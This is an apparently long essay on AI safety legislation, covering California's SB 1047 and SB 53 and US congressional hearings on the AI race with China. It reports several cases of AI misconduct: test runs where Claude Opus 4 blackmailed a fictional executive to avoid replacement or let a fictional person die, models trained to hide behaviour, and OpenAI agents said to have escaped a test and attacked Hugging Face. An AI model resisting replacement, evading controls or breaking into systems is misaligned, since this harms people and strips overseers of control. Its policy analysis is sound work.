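California's legislature passed two bills on catastrophic AI risk, both by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024. A year later he signed the second, SB 53, which requires much less of AI companies. Only a few state bills had addressed such risks, and SB 53 was the first to become law, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

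### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Wiener estimated that the largest models of early 2024 had used about a tenth of that computing power. Altman had told the US Senate that a computing threshold would be the easiest test.

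The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable gravity. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count. The provision on crimes comes closest to loss of control. Because it compares the model's conduct with a human crime, applying it would not have required deciding whether the model had goals of its own.

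Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it from theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included tests. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and could not go ahead if an unreasonable risk remained. The bill also required a yearly outside audit from 2026 and protected whistleblowers. If a violation hurt people, damaged property or imminently threatened public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, which was $10 million for the cheapest covered model.

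### Scientists on paper, advocates in the room

The best-known scientists supported the 2024 bill in writing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing that April, quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asking for "legislation with real teeth". Bengio called the bill a practical approach and a major step towards what he had recommended to legislators. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, said it was no longer obvious that the next models would be unable to copy themselves or cause catastrophic harm.

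Staff also cited Altman's written testimony to the US Senate to counter industry lobbyists. He had called it "vital" that AI companies follow safety requirements, including tests before release. Seven companies had promised similar measures at the White House. Staff concluded in their analysis that the companies had already committed to safeguards much like those in the bill.

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, replied that the bill forced developers to write "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". The staff pointed out that Altman, Amodei and leading researchers had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. The signatures rebut the charge that politicians invented the danger, but they are not evidence that it is real. METR's contributors had tested models and expressed uncertainty. Wiener accepted that existing models lacked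 the hazardous abilities and said only that they showed warning signs.

The Assembly's privacy committee took up the bill on 18 June 2024 and heard two witnesses from each side, who had two minutes each (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2024). None of the four was an AI safety researcher. The supporters were Sneha Revanur, the 19-year-old leader of the youth group Encode Justice, and Ari Kagan, a start-up founder who spoke for an economic policy group. The opponents were a scientist from a San Diego weather-forecasting company and Ronak Daylami, a lobbyist for the California Chamber of Commerce. Kagan mentioned the loss of the state's electric grid and another pandemic, "risks that current models do not pose but the next generation may".

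Committee member Jacqui Irwin asked what harm there would be in waiting until the risks were known. Wiener answered that lawmakers had waited too long on data privacy and social media. In Washington, senators usually did this reframing, but here the bill's own sponsor did it, probably because his colleagues already regretted their inaction on social media and had no similar experience with runaway AI.

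Irwin then asked what safety testing involved and how long it took. Wiener called on Chris Painter, policy director of METR, which took no position on the bill. Painter said that testing took a few weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands and several million dollars, a single-digit percentage of the cost of a $100 million training run. His estimate was useful evidence against the claim that small developers would face overwhelming costs, but it covered only cases in which the tests found no problems. A developer whose model failed would also have to pay for safeguards or delay its release, and no member asked what that might cost.

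Four members asked roughly ten questions in total, and Painter gave the only technical answer. Joe Patterson, the committee's vice-chair, asked whether the bill would block other lawsuits, and Wiener said it would not. Most of the other questions were about staffing, innovation, and how the bill compared with federal and European rules. The members largely took the danger as given and debated how to address it. Nobody asked how a model could escape control or how likely a catastrophe was, and nobody mentioned China. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said no one had come to her with objections to the definition of critical harm.

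### What the amendments answered

The bill changed a great deal between April and August. The table compares objections from the April analysis and June hearing with the text the legislature passed.

| Objection | Who raised it | The final text |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must rule out danger before they can train a model and find out | Industry coalition led by the Chamber of Commerce | Asks for a protocol before training and an assessment before release |
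| The bill also covers models of "similar performance", which nobody can define | Industry coalition; staff agreed it was unclear | Omits that test and adds the $100 million floor |
| Developers must follow guidance too vague to identify | Industry coalition | Tells developers only to "consider" guidance |
| Companies would mark their own homework | Future of Life Institute, a supporter | Requires annual outside audits |
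| The state will struggle to hire experts for its new regulator | Irwin | Replaces the planned division with a nine-member board that has fewer duties |
| Nobody can shut down copies that other people hold | Developers of open models | Limits the shutdown duty to models the developer controls |

The staff thought the coalition had misread the bill's training rule, because a developer who could not rule out danger could still train a model under safeguards. The legislature simplified the rule anyway. Wiener amended the bill again in August. He told KQED, a public broadcaster, that he wanted to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and the governor during a large budget deficit. Anthropic had written in July that it could not support the bill without changes to make it less rigid. The budget and Anthropic's objections may therefore have influenced the creation of the new board more than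 Irwin's question did.

Wiener said he had refused requests for a licensing system, for strict liability and for a right for private citizens to sue. These included both Altman's proposal to the US Senate and Hawley's. He called the result "light touch" and told members that a company that did its safety evaluation would be protected. The final text offered less protection, making the quality of a developer's protocol relevant but not conclusive in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

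### The dispute over open models

The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Start-ups and universities rely on such models because they cannot afford to train their own. But once someone has downloaded a copy, the developer cannot recall it, and a user with modest resources can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

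The original bill required developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model and everything built from it, which no developer of an open model could do. The committee's amendment fixed that problem. Bauer-Kahan said she expected developers to test a model before releasing it but understood that they could not control it afterwards.

Daylami replied that developers would still be liable for what others did with their models, and the bill's text largely supports her. It required developers to take reasonable care that neither the original model nor altered copies posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company planning to publish a powerful model would therefore have had to consider how easily others could remove its protections. This seems fair for a model that could help someone cause mass casualties, because publication cannot be undone.

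The opponents had a better argument about small firms. Wiener repeatedly said that the bill did not apply to start-ups. The weather scientist admitted that it would not cover his company's model, but he worried that large developers would hold back the models that companies like his adapt. The $100 million threshold did not address that concern. Neither side offered evidence about which developers would stop publishing, so it is unclear how serious the effect would have been. Chamber of Progress also argued that the bill's special treatment of models built on existing ones would entrench the largest companies.

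CalChamber (2024), the state Chamber of Commerce, also argued that the federal government was already addressing the matter. At the June hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked Daylami to name an enforceable federal rule that was inconsistent with the bill. Daylami did not name one and said her members wanted to see the results of the federal work first.

### The veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024 with 48 votes in favour (FastDemocracy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024), and the Senate gave final approval the next day. Eight Californian members of the US Congress had written to Newsom calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

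Newsom (2024) did not adopt that argument in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He wrote that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He objected that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it imposed strict standards on a large system's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the system in a high-risk setting. He said any law should rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

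The complaint about smaller models is an odd reason to veto the bill, since a law that covered them would have burdened the firms that opponents wanted to protect. The complaint about risky settings resembles IBM's call in the US Senate to regulate particular uses of AI. This approach works for a system that screens job applicants, but less well for a general model, whose users decide what to do with it after release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the state could not enforce limits on use once an unsafe system existed.

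Newsom had a stronger case in asking for evidence, since the bill's supporters said that no existing model could cause critical harm. Wiener told KQED that the risk was "not science fiction at all", because people were already trying to attack power grids and build chemical weapons. That supported the parts of the bill about misuse but not the part about a model acting by itself. However, the companies held much of the evidence Newsom wanted, and his veto stopped the audits and incident reports that would have revealed some of it.

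### The working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted leading AI experts to help the state, the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047.

Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), took no side on any particular bill. It proposed an approach it called "trust but verify", in which companies would design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but would have to disclose them so that others could check. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning. A government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, but one that waits may leave people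 exposed to serious harm. A disclosure law responds to this dilemma by producing the evidence for better rules later.

This made Wiener's task much easier. Uncertainty about the risk had counted against SB 1047 but was now the main reason to pass a disclosure law. He could also cite experts the governor had chosen. SB 53 had begun as a modest bill on whistleblowers and public computing. In July 2025 he used the group's recommendations to expand it to require disclosures from the largest companies, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

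### What SB 53 kept, dropped and added

SB 53 kept the computing threshold, some whistleblower protections and the duty to report incidents, but dropped the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
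| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care and withhold unreasonably risky models | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutdown | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

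In the summer of 2025, the bill still included annual outside audits, according to a California Assembly analysis. They would have started late to give an auditing industry time to grow. Under that version, developers would have had to disclose whether they could shut down their models, but not to keep that ability. The bill Newsom signed did not include the audits. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied.

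SB 53, which the California Legislature passed in September 2025, also added a requirement that large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of a model. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* gives the normal interval as three months. The requirement matters for loss of control, which could occur before a model's release.

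Critics said the law relied more on trust than on verification. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that favours stronger rules, notes that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough". Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* instead praises the law for leaving companies room to experiment. The disagreement is partly about what the law is for. Disclosure may be enough to inform a later law, but it does not by itself stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model.

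### Incident reporting, from testimony to statute

In July 2023 Blumenthal asked AI experts whether companies should have to report dangerous incidents. SB 1047 included such a requirement. Its first version sent the reports to a new state division, which would publish them without names. The final version sent them to the attorney general. It counted an event as an incident even if nobody was hurt, as long as the event "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", for example because a model acted without a user's request, its weights escaped or the developer's controls failed.

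The summer 2025 version of SB 53 required developers to report imminent threats to the authorities within 24 hours and required the attorney general to produce an annual summary of all incidents. By September, the California Assembly had put the Office of Emergency Services in charge of the reporting system and given developers 15 days to file ordinary reports.

The definition of a reportable incident changed more than the reporting deadline did. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) quotes the new definition, which covers theft of a model's weights that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and loss of control "causing death or bodily injury". The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test and shows a materially greater catastrophic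 risk. Under this wording, a company can lose control of a model without having to report it to the state, provided nobody is injured.

In July 2026, less than a year after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, KQED reported. Hugging Face had revealed the breach days earlier. The Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. This incident was unusual, however, because OpenAI's own agents had escaped a test and broken into another company.

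Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack, which is a reasonable reading of its text. The agents did something no user had asked for, OpenAI's controls failed, and the bill's reporting duty had no exception for tests. OpenAI could have argued that the break-in did not demonstrably raise the risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. It is harder to say whether the bill would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, thinks mandatory audits could have helped, but an auditor who checks that a company follows its protocol may still miss a software flaw that nobody knew about.

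### SB 53 in its first year

In February 2026, a watchdog group made the first public accusation under SB 53, claiming that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The law makes a company's published framework binding, which gives companies some reason to promise less in it.

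The law relies heavily on insiders to expose such breaches, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. SB 1047 would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. In August 2026, Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

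California does not fit the theory of focusing events neatly, because it passed both bills before any such incident. The attack did change OpenAI's position. According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), the company had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to toughen it in August 2026. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in September Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois, which have both adopted similar frameworks, called on AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact.

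In November Singer and colleagues wrote that California still needed to improve its incident information, its capacity to evaluate models, and its preparations for automated AI research, but they defended the law as a first step. Cuéllar, who helped lead the working group behind the law's approach, co-wrote the report and has since joined Anthropic. Two of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, told Mission Local they did not regret opposing it. Khanna said the federal government was the better regulator.

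## Hearings in Congress on the AI race with China, 2025 and 2026

By 2025, Congress, which Khanna thought the better regulator, had turned its attention to China. Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House, and committee chairs opened hearings by asking how America could win the AI race. Two of these hearings, held seven weeks apart, both began with the rivalry with China, but members heard very different accounts of what could go wrong.

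### The Senate Commerce hearing of May 2025

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired the first hearing on 8 May 2025. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), it was about how "removing regulatory barriers" could secure American dominance. The four witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, and Brad Smith of Microsoft. All were executives of companies that would gain from a faster build-out of AI. The committee heard no academics or safety researchers. Altman was testifying on Capitol Hill for the first time in two years. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) described the lawmakers he faced as "largely friendly and deferential".

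In the official record of the hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Cruz offered a choice between American "entrepreneurial freedom" and the "command and control policies of Europe". He cited the internet, which Congress regulated lightly in the 1990s, as evidence for the American approach. He said that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993, and that the American one was now more than 50% larger, almost entirely because of technology and shale. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of light regulation, and the early internet posed no danger like those Altman had described to senators in 2023.

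Cruz then told the witnesses that "standards" was often a code word for regulation. He cited California's SB 1047 as an example of copying Europe, saying it would have created a "DMV for AI model registration" and had been "overwhelmingly defeated". The legislature had passed the bill before the governor vetoed it, and the bill contained no licensing system.

He asked how harmful it would be to adopt "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." He said that American influence depended on having the products people most wanted to use, and that limits on training data, infrastructure or products would send customers elsewhere. The question covered only a heavy-handed version of approval, which made any other answer difficult. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, pointed out that nobody on the committee was proposing European-style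 approval.

Cruz later made the answers sound more uniform than they were. In Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*, he said all four witnesses had agreed that such rules would be disastrous. Su had endorsed Altman's comments in one sentence, and Smith had warned that approval requirements would slow innovation, but Intrator had said only that a patchwork of rules would cause friction.

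Altman was also unenthusiastic about federal standards. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to set them. "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," he said, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). The other three witnesses said yes. Altman told Cruz that he worried about setting standards too early, but did not mind if a government body adopted them once the industry had worked out what they should be. Companies would then decide how to test for danger before the government had a say.

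He was warmer in his written answers after the hearing. He suggested that NIST could develop better ways to measure what models can do, help align countries' rules for frontier models, and set technical standards for AI agents. He also praised OpenAI's voluntary testing partnership with the government's AI Safety Institute.

Most other questions concerned electricity, permits, chips, jobs and deepfakes. John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, came closest to raising loss of control when he asked, "what about the singularity", a term for the point at which AI improves itself faster than people can follow. Altman said he was excited but cautious, and that AI tools would start "helping us to create next and future iterations". He recommended "humility and some caution" but did not say what might go wrong, and Fetterman did not ask. Fetterman had just called Altman "the expert" and later compared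 the witnesses to Edison.

Altman had once predicted that AI would become superhumanly persuasive well before it became superhuman in general. Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, asked him in writing whether the law should ban such persuasion. Altman replied that OpenAI's tools supported the freedom to learn and create and that its systems had robust guardrails, but he did not say whether he favoured a ban.

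### Why Altman's position changed

In 2023 Altman had wanted licences only for models more capable than those of the time. In 2025 he no longer asked for licences and opposed requiring approval. The two positions could be consistent if he thought such models were still far off, but he said in his prepared statement that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's time in office, which had less than four years left.

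Commercial and political interests are one explanation for why Altman did not ask for licences in 2025. By May of that year more than 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so delaying a model's release cost OpenAI much more than it would have in 2023. Altman complained that European procedures already delayed the company's launches there. He had stood beside Trump in January to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure, and he needed federal help with power and permits. Asking for licences would have annoyed both Trump, who had reversed much of his predecessor's AI policy, and Cruz, who planned a bill to loosen rules further.

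Altman's answers about past promises suggest that he was paying attention to politics. When Schatz asked in writing whether OpenAI still kept the voluntary commitments it had made under President Biden, Altman said only that the company "continues to prioritize" safe development. He answered more directly about similar commitments from an international summit in Seoul, saying that OpenAI remained committed to them.

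When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no. He said some policy was good, but that he had become more afraid of it going too far "as I have learned more about how the world works." He had some grounds for this fear, since he had seen European rules delay products he considered safe, and state legislatures were considering dozens of AI bills. He still supported some oversight, including testing by outsiders and a risk-based approach to regulation.

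Schatz did not ask Altman what he had learned, and Altman did not say. Altman's European example shows that requiring approval has drawbacks, which nobody disputed in 2023 either, but it is little evidence on whether a system approaching AGI needs an outside check. Self-interest therefore explains the timing better, although a chief executive can sincerely come to believe what suits his company. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked for a tougher SB 53, which could also have been a response to new evidence or to new political pressure.

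### Beall's two races

The House Select Committee on China investigates America's rivalry with the Chinese Communist Party and makes recommendations, but it cannot send bills to the floor. It met on 25 June 2025 to examine how America could outpace authoritarian regimes in AI, according to its *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025). The chairman, Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, said the country was in "a new Cold War".

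Mark Beall, who led government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, and had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, argued before the House Select Committee on China that America was in two races rather than one (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). The first was a contest with China for commercial, military and diplomatic advantage, which he called an ancient game with new pieces. The second was a race towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such a system whichever country built it.

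To compete with China, Beall recommended keeping advanced chips and models away from China's military, removing obstacles to American deployment, and selling American AI to allies. For superintelligence, he asked Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risks of losing control of AI and of its use as a weapon. If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he wanted a narrow dialogue with China about safeguards, provided each side could verify what the other was doing.

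Distinguishing the two races lets a legislator be tough on China and still worry about loss of control. But both races involve the same companies, chips and models. Beall called for "deregulation and acceleration" to help America compete, and much of that would also bring superintelligence closer. The government would learn about the danger from his testing programme, but he did not say what it should do if the results were bad and China refused to talk.

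### What Clark said, and what members asked

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, told the committee that winning the race was necessary but not sufficient, because "we have to get safety right." He expected that it might be possible to build what he called a "country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027.

Clark illustrated misalignment with a test of one of his own company's models. Anthropic had asked Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and given it access to emails implying that an executive would soon replace the model and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive kept it running. Clark said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly in tests, but that the situation was extreme and nobody had yet seen such behaviour in real use. He then applied the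 finding to China, saying, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." He recommended strict controls on chip exports and more federal money for testing models.

Fourteen members asked questions. The table sorts the main ones.

| Type | Members and subjects |
|---|---|
| Technical mechanism | Krishnamoorthi and Dunn, on models that resist replacement; Moran, on automated AI research |
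| Likelihood and timing | Tokuda, on whether states might lose control of AI |
| Company conduct | Hinson, on Anthropic's political connections; Tokuda, on whether AI firms should pay for infrastructure |
| Legal liability | None |
| Foreign competition | Eleven members, most often on chips, energy and Chinese models |
| Present harms | Krishnamoorthi, on eating disorders; Carson, on propaganda; Brown and Khanna, on jobs |

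Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* to show "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He said that no AI, American or Chinese, "should be released until we know it is safe", and promised a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values. He later described another Anthropic test, in which a model let a fictional human die to avoid being replaced, and asked Clark to confirm it. Clark said models sometimes did this in extreme scenarios, and confirmed the account when pressed.

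Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, brought up the blackmail and asked, "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?" Clark told him not to worry, because American companies did this research, published it and increasingly worked with the government on it. Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could behave well for months and then change. Clark said developers could train such hidden behaviour into a model. He added that one of his teams would need about a month to test a model for it, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

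Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, understood that AI systems might soon do their own research. He asked how America could use this while keeping China from doing the same, and what "red line" China must not cross. Clark replied that nobody would want a system that "very occasionally tries to blackmail you" to design its successor. Beall put the red line at the point where a system could build its own successors, a limit that applied equally to American companies. Moran agreed with Beall and repeated that America had to win.

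The five-minute limit prevented witnesses from answering some of the most relevant questions. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI. Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist and the third witness, said the world was very far from such an agreement. Beall began to list what it should cover, but Moulton's time ran out as Beall reached superintelligence. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether loss of control by any country, including America, "could give rise to an independent AGI or ASI [artificial superintelligence] actor". She had spent most of her time on budget cuts and infrastructure, so she had to ask for written answers.

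Members also asked about a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which Congress was then considering as part of a budget bill. In May, Cruz had asked his witnesses whether they would support ten years without comprehensive state rules, and Altman had said he wanted one light federal framework. Clark also wanted a federal framework, but said states should remain free to act until one existed. Congress soon dropped the moratorium from the bill. On the day of the House hearing, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced a separate bill to stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI models. That bill addressed espionage but not loss of control.

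### Did Clark understate the danger?

Some people who worry about superintelligence were pleased with the hearing. Zvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes the commentator Peter Wildeford calling it "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". That is generous, since Blumenthal had spent much longer on shutdown and countermeasures in July 2023. Zvi was encouraged by the good questions but frustrated with Clark. He accuses Anthropic of knowing the situation is worse than the public realises and hiding this for strategic reasons.

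Two of Clark's answers support the milder charge that he understated the danger. Publishing research was a poor reason for telling Dunn not to worry, because it tells people about a problem without solving it. Tests can also go wrong, as the Hugging Face attack later showed. Clark also reassured Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, about work, saying that AI mostly made people more productive for now and that other effects might come later. As Zvi points out, Clark's own chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that AI could automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

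Clark's reply to Khanna is harder to defend. Khanna asked whether high-risk systems needed some mandatory outside checks. Clark said it was too early for that because experts first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. Yet he expected transformative AI in about 18 months. On that schedule, Congress would have had about six months to debate, pass and enforce a law before such systems arrived.

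Clark also had reasons for caution. The blackmail occurred in an artificial setting, and presenting it as a forecast would have gone beyond the evidence. The committee had met to discuss China, and some members already distrusted Anthropic. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked how the company managed conflicts of interest, given that members of its team had held roles in the Biden administration and at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Clark answered that the company's goal was to "win the race and make technology that can be relied on". A more alarming answer might have confirmed her suspicion. Zvi acknowledges this dilemma but thinks Clark chose badly.

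The accusation that Anthropic hid what it knew is weaker. Zvi doesn't identify any finding that Anthropic concealed, and Clark volunteered the blackmail result in his opening statement. He also gave a date for powerful AI and warned about models designing their successors. Altman had told the Senate much less seven weeks earlier. Clark's reassurances did more harm than his omissions, because Dunn had asked him directly whether to worry.

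### The argument from competition

Members and witnesses at both hearings relied on the argument, rarely set out in full, that America would lose its lead if it slowed AI development, that China would not slow down in return, and that losing the lead would be worse than the added risk of going fast. The conclusion that America should not slow down follows only if all three claims are true. Senator Ruben Gallego raised the problem of China again at the September 2026 hearing on rogue AI agents.

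Mahnken argued that slowing down would lose America its lead, and said the country could fail if it took "counsel of our fears" and let China overtake it. Senator Cynthia Lummis put the lead at about six months, and Altman said it was "not a huge amount of time". When Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suggested that safety and speed were in conflict, Clark disagreed and compared safety features to airbags, which had helped to sell more cars. But airbags sell because they protect the buyer, and a company may have less reason to pay for safety features that protect other people.

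Beall had a better reply, which was that America can preserve its lead by slowing China as well as by speeding up itself. Mahnken had called China a "fast follower" that improves on other people's inventions. If so, as Zvi argues, answering each copy by moving faster gives China something newer to copy, and protecting models from theft may do more to preserve the lead than releasing them sooner. Some precautions also cause little delay. METR estimates that safety tests take a few weeks, and a developer can train its next model during that time.

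This reply has limits. By one estimate that Beall cited, smugglers took about 100,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 despite export controls. Su and Smith had told the Senate that shortages push engineers to find other methods, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had done. Weeks of testing probably wouldn't put America at serious risk of falling behind, but a pause of a year or more could.

The claim that China would not slow down was important but poorly supported. Mahnken said only that it was his "suspicion" that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risk. China's leaders have their own reasons to fear a system they cannot control, and they might accept limits that also bind America. Washington and Moscow negotiated nuclear arms limits while they were enemies. Evidence that China would ignore a unilateral American slowdown therefore does not show that it would reject a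 mutual one. A mutual slowdown would be difficult to verify, because it is much harder to tell what a company is training inside a data centre than to count missiles. Beall made his proposed dialogue conditional on solving this problem, but nobody at the hearing explained how to solve it.

Cruz was the bluntest in claiming that losing the race would be worse. He had asked Elon Musk about the risk of "killer robots annihilating humanity", and Musk had put it at 20% within a decade. Cruz told Fox Business that if there were going to be killer robots, he would "rather they be American killer robots than Chinese". Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, told the House committee that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower that set the rules for everyone else.

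Both men assumed that someone would control the result. If people lose control of a superintelligence, no country gains an advantage from having built it. The chance and harm of Chinese dominance therefore have to be weighed against those of losing control. If, for illustration, a period of extra caution raised the chance of China taking the lead by ten percentage points and cut the chance of losing control by two, caution would be worthwhile if losing control were more than five times as bad as China taking the lead. A person who thinks losing control could mean human extinction would probably accept that trade, while one who expects a large but recoverable cyberattack would not. No witness offered estimates of this kind.

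A defender of racing can answer that a Chinese lead would make loss of control more likely. Clark said that DeepSeek's models carried the same risks as American ones but lacked the precautions that Anthropic and others applied. If Chinese developers are less careful, slowing down at home could move the danger abroad instead of reducing it. This is a serious objection to any delay long enough for China to pull ahead, but not to short delays for testing or to the security measures that both Beall and Clark recommended.

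### Chips, debt and jobs in June 2026

A year later, the House Select Committee on China held another hearing on AI. In an opening statement published by his office, Representative André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, recalled that the 2025 hearing had made it "very clear" that the stakes of the competition with China could not be higher. That competition was the official subject of the 2025 hearing, but it was also the topic that least required Beall's or Clark's expertise.

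The Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on 11 June 2026 titled "AI and the American Dream: Promoting Innovation, Affordability, and American Dominance" (AI Now Institute, 2026). In her opening statement, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the committee's senior Democrat, spoke about electricity bills, the debts of AI companies, jobs and chip sales to China, but did not mention loss of control. The Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026), a release from the committee's Democrats, reproduces only Warren's exchanges, so it is evidence only of her priorities. The committee is responsible for banks and export controls, so debt and chips were natural subjects for it.

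Warren had invited Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, but he declined. She asked David Feith, who had served on Trump's National Security Council, how worried the country should be about American chips reaching China. "I think, very worried," he said. He cited military use and domestic repression, and said the chips would also help Chinese firms compete with American cloud companies abroad. Market share had also been a main concern of the Senate Commerce witnesses, but they had used it to argue for selling American chips more widely.

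Warren also said AI companies were on track to spend $7 trillion on infrastructure by 2030, much of it borrowed, and asked what would happen to ordinary families if the bubble burst. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute predicted layoffs, damage to pensions and possibly a credit freeze. Warren then asked each witness whether the government should bail out AI companies. Two said no, and the other two avoided a direct answer.

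Warren used the hearing to press for three bills on chips, including the Chip Security Act, which would help the government track smuggled chips. Moolenaar had promoted that act at the House hearing a year earlier, where Beall called such measures essential. Warren asked Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, to let the committee vote on all three bills that month, and he replied by asking whether she would yield the rest of her time.

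## Superintelligence in the House of Lords and the Joint Committee on Human Rights

Members of Congress had treated China as a reason not to slow down. In early 2026, members of Britain's House of Lords debated whether to ask every country, including China, not to build superintelligence. The Lords is Parliament's unelected second chamber, and its members, called peers, include many former ministers, academics and business leaders. Peers discussed the subject three times in four weeks. No expert testified, so the peers themselves quoted scientists, company heads and the security service MI5. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has up to six members from each House, questioned experts in person that winter.

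### Three discussions without witnesses

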